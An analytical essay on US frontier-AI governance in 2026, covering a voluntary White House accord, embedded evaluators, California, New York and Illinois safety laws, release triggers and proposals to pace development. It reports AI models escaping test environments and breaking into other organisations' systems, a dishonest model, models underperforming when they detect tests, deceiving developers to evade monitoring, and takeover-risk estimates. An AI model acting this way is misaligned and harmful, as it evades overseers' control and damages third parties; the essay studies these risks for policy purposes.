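Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google, along with Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. The document itself has the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its terms, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out at length, consist mainly of four layers of control that each company should put in place:

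1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and check for misalignment during training and deployment. They deal with cybersecurity and with biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
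4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. All of this is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump described it as morally binding. The signatories committed to the steps whether or not they become law, saying only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

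President Joe Biden's White House had taken a firmer view that voluntary commitments should lead to binding obligations. When it obtained such commitments from seven companies in July 2023, its *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described them as "only a first step". Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that the pledges did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The Accord partly fills that gap with its external auditor and board committee, but each company finds its own auditor, and Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the 2023 commitments, have not signed it.

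The Accord's main weakness is that the auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could find that xAI's honesty test works as designed, and so approve a model that was dishonest 49 per cent of the time. Three months earlier, the law professor Ignacio Cofone had described the wider pattern in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026), warning that AI providers were increasingly setting the standards against which others measure their systems.

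An auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the Accord also needs rules for auditors, because those who do the work properly will otherwise lose business to those who don't. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the Accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

Developers' public commitments are already partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can treat a company's false claims about its own practices as deception, so a developer that announced an audit and never held one would risk legal action. This makes public promises more credible than private ones, but it also gives companies a reason to make few promises and word them vaguely.

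### Embedded evaluators

An outside auditor who visits once a year depends on what the company chooses to show. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company instead host a team of embedded evaluators. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for its competitors.

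On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR staff had begun work with employee-like access. It also named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an evaluator and said Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

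Six METR employees now have workspace and company equipment at Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can make them remove certain sensitive details. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

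The first results came on 5 November, when METR published its review of the risk report and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. They still cannot check the conclusions themselves, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

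Critics had already questioned whether METR could restrain Anthropic. The newsletter writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) that METR lacks the independence and staff to do so, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

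METR has since shown some independence. Its staff publicly contradicted Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would probably not have done. It is also a nonprofit and has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Accenture, by contrast, has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation, because in December 2025 it agreed to train about 30,000 of its staff on Anthropic's Claude models and to sell services built on them. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may meet these criteria because it is a very large firm, but they evidently allow a business partner to serve as an evaluator.

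Anthropic's evaluators do lack the authority of bank supervisors, because Anthropic invited them and could ask them to leave, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors. Giving outsiders deep access also gives thieves another way in. METR, which evaluates AI models, had two security incidents in 2026, and in one, attackers stole a key to models that were already public.

### Who gains from the rules

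The political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but doubts that this should reassure anyone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slowdown. If every company slows to the same speed, the leader stays ahead. Amodei's essay supports this reading, since it recommends coordinated pacing partly because developers could do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

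Karpf expects embedded evaluators to fail because of money. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers they work beside earn will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. If the company's funders match the engineers' pay, the evaluators depend on the people they are supposed to check. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

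Self-interest does not make a proposal wrong, however. The leading company has the most to lose if it slows down and its rivals do not, and it is the only one that could slow the frontier by acting alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan, although it would freeze their companies in second place or lower. A better test is whether a rule would ever make its author give up something valuable. Anthropic's evaluators have so far caused it some embarrassment, and nobody outside the company can tell whether they have delayed a model.

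Sacks makes the opposite complaint about the same company. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to promote rules that would burden start-ups. He called this regulatory capture, which usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Anthropic replied that the California law it had supported, SB 53, exempted smaller companies from its main duties. Karpf and Sacks could each be partly right, because a large company can gain both from strict rules that keep competitors out and from having no regulator. Industry pressure has certainly led to less regulation. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to new models. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), the final version cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry.

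None of the Accord's signatories is free of such pressure:

- Anthropic warned investors, in a leaked prospectus, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while describing a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion.
- OpenAI postponed its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.
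- Google, Meta and xAI all compete with those two for customers and engineers, so each day of testing has a price for them as well.
- Nvidia sells chips to the others and would lose sales if they trained fewer models.

### Incidents at three companies, and warnings inside OpenAI

Disclosures in 2026 give some idea of how well developers' safeguards have worked. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and then entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the environment meant to hold them. All three companies had published frameworks, and Anthropic had done more than most to promote the race to the top.

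Supporters of developer-led safety can point out that the companies disclosed these failures themselves. In his September essay, Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had been its own, which is how lessons ought to spread in a race to the top. But the disclosures don't show which company is the most careful, since a company may report few or no incidents because its safeguards work or because it didn't search its records thoroughly.

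A company can also know about a danger and fail to act on it. According to a *New York Times* report that Basu cites, OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack other systems.

Those warnings support the claim that developers know their systems best, but the people who gave them did not decide what to do about them. The Accord's board committee might help, since it would hear directly from the teams that run the controls. But if the board sides with the executives, worried employees in a voluntary system can do little except resign or talk to a journalist.

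## The case for requiring disclosure now and preparing stricter rules

Since January 2026, a California disclosure law, SB 53, has protected AI company employees who assess or manage the gravest risks if they report a concern to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Many of the law's supporters regard it as a first stage. They want governments to collect evidence and build expertise now so that stricter rules can follow quickly if they prove necessary.

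Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this approach as an answer to the evidence dilemma. Because companies hold much of the technical knowledge, the state trusts them to design safeguards and disclose the supporting evidence, and public bodies then check the companies' claims. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Several of them worked on the report that led to the law, and one, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic.

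### Building the capacity to regulate

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI make the most general version of the argument. They think that AI as disruptive as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that it will eventually need some regulation, though they don't claim to know what kind. Much of their case also depends on the assumption that a competent regulator takes a long time to build. An agency cannot hire engineers, set up secure communications and learn to test models in the month after an alarming result, so it has to start before anyone knows exactly what the work will be for.

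Winter and Bullock recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, secure channels for sharing information with allies, and the capacity to test models before release. They also want legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. They reject the precautionary principle partly because it gives regulators little guidance on what to regulate.

They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but to have almost no effect on innovation. That is plausible for salaries and secure computers, but less so for the mandatory tests they also want governments to be able to carry out, because a test can delay a release. Companies may also reasonably fear what a future administration would do with a well-staffed agency and flexible powers.

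California's experience supports their argument about lead times. The governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024. SB 53 took effect 15 months later, on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The state's first yearly summary of incidents is due in January 2027, 27 months after the veto.

### Disclosure, triggers and review dates

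Disclosure gives officials information but does not commit them to using it. Triggers are meant to create that commitment. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay deployment, or even development, until they are. People who disagree about whether a capability will ever appear can still agree on what should happen if it does. A sceptic gives up little by accepting such a rule, because they expect it never to apply. Frontier safety frameworks consist largely of such commitments.

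A trigger based only on the size of the main training run will miss some recent gains. Xavier points out that these came from further training after the main run and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. SB 53 uses training computation only to decide which developers it covers, and it counts later fine-tuning but not the computation a model does when it answers.

Review dates let governments correct rules that turn out to be wrong. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding boilers. They ask whether AI regulators will make a similar mistake, and argue that a government should treat changing a rule as normal rather than embarrassing, an approach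 they call regulatory learning. They admit that this is difficult, because agreement on a rule is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability.

A fixed review date helps because nobody has to win an argument for reopening the rule. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the law's main definitions, although the legislature can ignore them. Xavier would have public bodies review their own AI rules every three or six months, with the reviews covering near misses and changes to models. An expiry date is stronger, since the rule lapses unless legislators renew it. That suits people who fear that bad rules will last forever, but a good rule would also lapse if the legislature were deadlocked.

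### One trigger, from test result to legal duty

Suppose a large developer's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of completing a laboratory procedure used in making a pathogen. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's text, under which the case would go like this:

1. The developer publishes its framework, which has to explain how it sets and tests its thresholds and how it applies safeguards when a model crosses one.
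2. It runs the test. Forty novices try the procedure with the model's help and 12 succeed, while only 4 of another 40 succeed without it. The success rate has tripled, so the model has crossed the threshold.
3. The developer now has a legal duty to apply the safeguards, because SB 53 requires a large developer to "comply with" its own framework.
4. By the time of release, it publishes a summary of the assessment, the result, the part outside evaluators played and the other steps it took. A materially misleading statement about the risk is a separate violation, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith.
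5. If the developer releases the model without the safeguards, the attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The state can therefore enforce a threshold that the developer wrote, but the developer can also change it. Under SB 53, a company must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to make the change. It could apparently see the test result, raise the threshold from doubling to quadrupling, release the model and publish its justification a few weeks later. The public would probably notice, since the company has to summarise its assessment at release, but the change would be legal.

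### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California first tried to set some safeguards itself through SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, be able to shut them down promptly and undergo yearly outside audits (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Its liability provisions for developers were among the most controversial, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts SB 1047's maximum penalties at 10 per cent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or $50 million and $150 million for a model that took $500 million of computing.

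Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from an industry association, reports that he considered it too broad and not properly based on risk. The same month, he asked Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Cuéllar to help the state find a better approach. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, took no position on any bill but recommended transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and thresholds that officials can revise.

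Wiener then amended SB 53, a bill he had already introduced, to put those recommendations into law. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the amended bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". It dropped the yearly audits and gave developers 15 days to report an incident, up from 72 hours. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 further. At least one change broadened the bill, however. An earlier draft covered risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the final law covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or the same damage.

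New York's original RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing models they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm (MultiState, *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*). Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill with California's text almost word for word, and legislators won back a few stricter terms (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025). Illinois then became the first state to require yearly independent audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

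### The three state laws compared

The amended New York text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For Illinois, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the law's definitions with those of the other two states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the penalties and starting dates, and Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, lists the reporting deadlines.

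| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same thresholds | Closely follows the other two |
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new or substantially modified model | The same, but the framework must go into detail | A safety framework, and disclosures about substantially modified models |
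| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

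Because the state laws are similar, companies don't have to write a different framework for each state, but the states will also learn less from one another than if they had tried different approaches. The main differences are Illinois's audits and New York's new office in its Department of Financial Services. Large developers pay for that office, which can write further reporting rules and must suggest updates to the law every year from 2028. The office is closer to the standing capacity that Winter and Bullock want than anything in SB 53.

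Federal law could still override all three. President Trump has issued an order seeking to preempt state AI rules, and a Justice Department task force is targeting such rules, including California's. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would create a federal framework and, for three years, displace state laws on developing AI models. By early December 2026, nobody had formally introduced it in Congress. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

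Under the EU's AI Act, incidents are mainly harms that have already happened (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, with one exception. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, that counts as an incident even if no one is hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

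OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and no injuries have been reported. Whether California's law required a report probably depends on whether the models had deceived OpenAI, which is a strange condition for a reporting duty. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries routinely use such systems. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

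### What counts as evidence

Bommasani and colleagues count as evidence "not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis". They accept modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and comparisons with earlier technologies. If only observed harm counted, a disclosure law could not lead to stricter rules until somebody got hurt. Medicine can give priority to randomised trials because its scientific foundations are stronger than those of AI testing, which is not yet a rigorous science.

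Dean Ball opposes ambitious early rules because rules are hard to undo. Bommasani and colleagues point out that early technical designs are hard to undo too, and they want developers and officials to assess risks while the designs can still change. Both points are correct, and a government could act on both by asking for early risk assessments while putting off detailed rules.

The broader definition includes evidence that varies widely in strength. A trial in which a model helps novices with a dangerous procedure shows what the model can do, but not how often anyone would use it that way. A simulation of an epidemic that such help could cause rests on many more assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe is much stronger against the simulation than against the trial.

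Rishi Bommasani and a partly different group of colleagues defended evidence-based policy again in *Science* in 2025. They argued that systematic evidence should inform AI policy, and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell are more suspicious of the phrase "evidence-based policy". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they warn that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, and that industries have previously called for more evidence to delay regulation, as the tobacco industry did in the 1960s.

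For now, both groups recommend laws that make companies produce evidence, so people with quite different worries can support SB 53. Their disagreement matters when the evidence is still missing. A company has less reason to look for proof if it knows regulators will wait for it, and it owns the models that outsiders would need to test. Casper and his colleagues therefore seem right that governments cannot treat a lack of evidence about AI as a sign of safety. But to know whether a particular restriction would work, a government still needs the kind of evidence that Bommasani and his colleagues ask for.

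### Why Amodei moved beyond disclosure

Anthropic supported all three state laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explains why the company favoured disclosure and why he now thinks that stage is over. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or misbehave on its own, but not what form those risks would take or how best to test for and reduce them. A detailed law would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. Disclosure would let people watch the risks emerge, and legislators could use that evidence to write precise rules later.

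His other reason was political. Most policymakers saw AI as something like the latest consumer app, and measures such as transparency laws "felt like all that was possible". This explains Anthropic's choice, but it doesn't show that disclosure was the best policy.

He changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity. He expects biological risks to follow, perhaps soon, and then risks from AI acting on its own. He now wants binding rules, including government power to block the release of unsafe models.

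The new evidence came mostly from building a more capable model, and the disclosure laws contributed little. SB 53 had been in force for only about five months, and the other two laws had not taken effect. No one had decided in advance what finding would end the disclosure stage. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act specifies a result that would oblige legislators to consider stricter rules, so adopting such rules depends on people like Amodei persuading them. A trigger in the laws could have made that persuasion less necessary.

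Others differ from Amodei mainly in wanting to move more slowly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, still called mandated transparency "the right starting point" in October, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues wrote in November that once-hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns", but they concentrated on making SB 53 work well.

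### Wrong triggers and ignored triggers

A trigger can fail because the test behind it is too crude. In the pathogen example, a model that triples novices' success rate, from 10 to 30 per cent, should set off a trigger set at doubling. But with only 40 people in each group, chance would keep the trigger from going off about one time in six. A larger trial would be more reliable but would take longer and cost more. The calculation also assumes that the model does its best, which it may not do, since some models can now tell when they are being tested.

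Triggers also cover only dangers that somebody has anticipated. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. It does not include Ball's main worry, the concentration of power in a few companies. Regular reviews can add missing dangers, provided the reviews keep pace with them.

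Developers can ignore even a well-chosen trigger. A trigger takes effect when a model has just become much more capable, which is when the model is worth the most and delay is most expensive. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause before it ever had to carry it out. SB 53 was already in force, but it requires only that developers publish and justify such a change. A company can also deny that its model has crossed a threshold, as the disagreement between METR and Anthropic over automated research shows. Illinois's auditors will check whether developers comply with the law, but under all three laws the developers still write the thresholds.

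A government could avoid some of these problems by writing the trigger into law and letting an outside body run the test. But it would then have to choose the threshold itself, and Amodei thought in 2024 that nobody knew enough to do that.

### Disclosure without the power to stop a release

The state senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, said it was about "putting responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. But a developer could honestly publish a weak framework, follow it fully and still release a dangerous model. Moses observes that no Californian law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company large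 enough to face it. New York forbids large developers to operate there without filing a statement identifying their owners and contacts, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Disclosure can change what companies do, since staff can point to a published promise when executives want to cut a test short. But the public will see only part of the evidence, because developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Legislators will receive anonymised totals, and may learn little from them when only a handful of companies are reporting.

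The case for disclosure therefore depends heavily on whether stricter rules follow quickly. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors and kill switches, two years after he vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Legislators introduced new bills on self-improving AI and independent oversight that December. A California bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two thirds of legislators vote for it to apply sooner.

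## The case for approval before release and limits on the pace of development

Under the disclosure laws, a developer can release a dangerous model as long as it is honest about the danger. Supporters of pre-release approval want a public authority that can refuse permission. Many of them also support limits on the pace of development, because an authority that examines models one at a time has little influence over how fast AI improves.

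### Early proposals for licences and inspection

Developers were among the first to ask for such rules. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would have to accept inspections, audits, safety tests and limits on deployment. They also suggested that the leading projects could agree to limit how much capabilities grow each year. They wanted developers below the threshold to be able to work without licences or audits.

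Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed a domestic version in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They thought frontier models were hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and a model spreads quickly once somebody copies or publishes it. Under their proposal, developers would assess risks before deployment, let outsiders examine the model, use the results to decide on release, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. A regulator would need registration and reporting rules to know what companies were building, and the power to enforce these standards, possibly through licences. They also acknowledged the risk of regulatory capture.

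Altman asked a Senate committee for a licensing agency in May 2023, but in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

### An aviation-style regulator

By 2026 the most prominent advocate of approval was Dario Amodei. When he decided in June that disclosure was no longer enough, Amodei took as his model the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. He compares frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if their makers are careless. Anthropic published a framework for binding audits along with his essay, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. The process would run as follows:

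1. A developer whose model exceeds a set amount of training computation submits it to a qualified outside tester.
2. The tester assesses four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner.
3. The government considers the assessment and can block or reverse the release if the risks are unacceptable.
4. Throughout, the developer guards its model against theft and promptly reports incidents in any of the four areas.

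The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Private testers would probably be easier to staff, but the inspections would have to stop them from winning business by being lenient. Amodei would allow releases to be blocked only because of the four risks, and would add protection against political favouritism. He thinks stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI systems come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

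The FAA allows aircraft at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and engineers can test parts to learn how often they fail. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model, so AI regulators would have to approve or refuse it on much weaker evidence.

In September, Amodei also called for limits on the pace of development. He had two new worries: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps, which could happen in any order. Every frontier company would host embedded evaluators, who could verify any later promise to slow down. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Democracies would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian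 states, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

On 30 November Amodei turned this into an outline for a federal law with five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploy one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine every frontier model, and the government can block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
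3. Every frontier company hosts embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle goes much further than the June proposal, which would let the government block only deployment. Amodei also wants states to remain free in most areas to pass laws stricter than the federal one, and he wants developers to stay liable for carelessness even if they comply with federal law. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points. He disagrees with the plan's optimistic assumption that good engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

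### What a speed limit would restrict

More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government in July to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. But pacing is harder to define than to support. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". He expects governments to attempt it anyway, and fears they will adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

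The most detailed proposal so far for limiting the pace of development is *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, published in August 2026. The simplest of its four options is a temporary pause on improving frontier models until the government can manage something more precise. The other three limit, respectively, computing power, the models that researchers may use, and risk itself.

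A company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making its models more capable. It could keep earning money from its existing models. To close a loophole, the company would also have to agree not to train on its customers' data or buy AI-generated data from others.

Safety research is harder to police because methods that make a model more reliable usually make it more useful too. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research. A company that used this allowance to improve its products would then pay for the work and share the benefit with every competitor. But publication may discourage researchers from experimenting on the company's best models if that would reveal how they work. The group suggests starting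 with a minimum of 5 per cent and raising it once the arrangement works.

One option would let a company use a model to automate AI research only if it had finished training the model some time earlier, perhaps nine months. The company's newest and least understood systems then could not sabotage the training of their successors. Customers would also probably get a model before the company could use it to automate research, which would give the public more warning.

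Amodei's speed limit is a milder version. It would begin with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum. In the group's illustration, development at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk, and regulation lowers that to about 40 per cent without letting China overtake. Each of three companies could then run a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month. If those risks are independent, the chance of getting through *n* months without a takeover is 0.99^(3*n*), or about 58 per cent after 18 months.

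The group admits that a risk limit of 1 per cent a month is extraordinarily permissive. The limit is attractive because a company could meet it either by slowing down or by becoming safer, for instance by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow. But it depends on the kind of risk estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify. In August the group called this its ideal system, if governments could run it well. By December it was arguing that governments should limit computing power for the present instead of pacing development this way.

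### Measuring and checking

In November Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, simplified the second option to a single cap, under which at most 15 per cent of a company's computing power could go to research that makes its models more capable. In their example of an unregulated company, that share is 64 per cent. The company would show that it was complying in four steps:

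1. It logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip type, the hours used, the person responsible and the model or data involved.
2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, then sorts the jobs with a mixture of AI and human reviewers. Research that makes models more capable counts towards the cap even if it also makes them safer.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error.
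4. An independent auditor checks the logs and the sorting.

A longer version on the proposal's website concedes that this basic method would not work in a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. Larsen and Dean think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent with further measures. If they mean 6 per cent of all computing power, a company that reported using 15 per cent for this research could really be using 21 per cent. That would weaken the cap, but the company would still do far less of this research than before.

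Waiting periods need the same accounts. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that a company can break nearly any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Someone must also establish when the wait began. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), a researcher who posts as annawang proposes that the developer send the auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact parameters. For at least ten days after that, staff could test the model for safety but not use it for anything else. If they used a different version, its hash would not match the one the auditor holds.

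### How much time pacing would gain

Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger. Several researchers have since estimated how much time particular measures would gain:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one large training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new model for research | 2 weeks before AI can do all AI research, and 4 before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
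| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |
| A 15 per cent cap on capability research from January 2027 | About a year before AI research speeds up explosively |

The cap's figure comes from Larsen and Dean, and the rest from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence, estimating that the 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. These estimates draw on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't confirm one another, and the group stresses how uncertain that modelling is. The delays are short because researchers carry on during a wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, though this reason doesn't depend on the details of the modelling.

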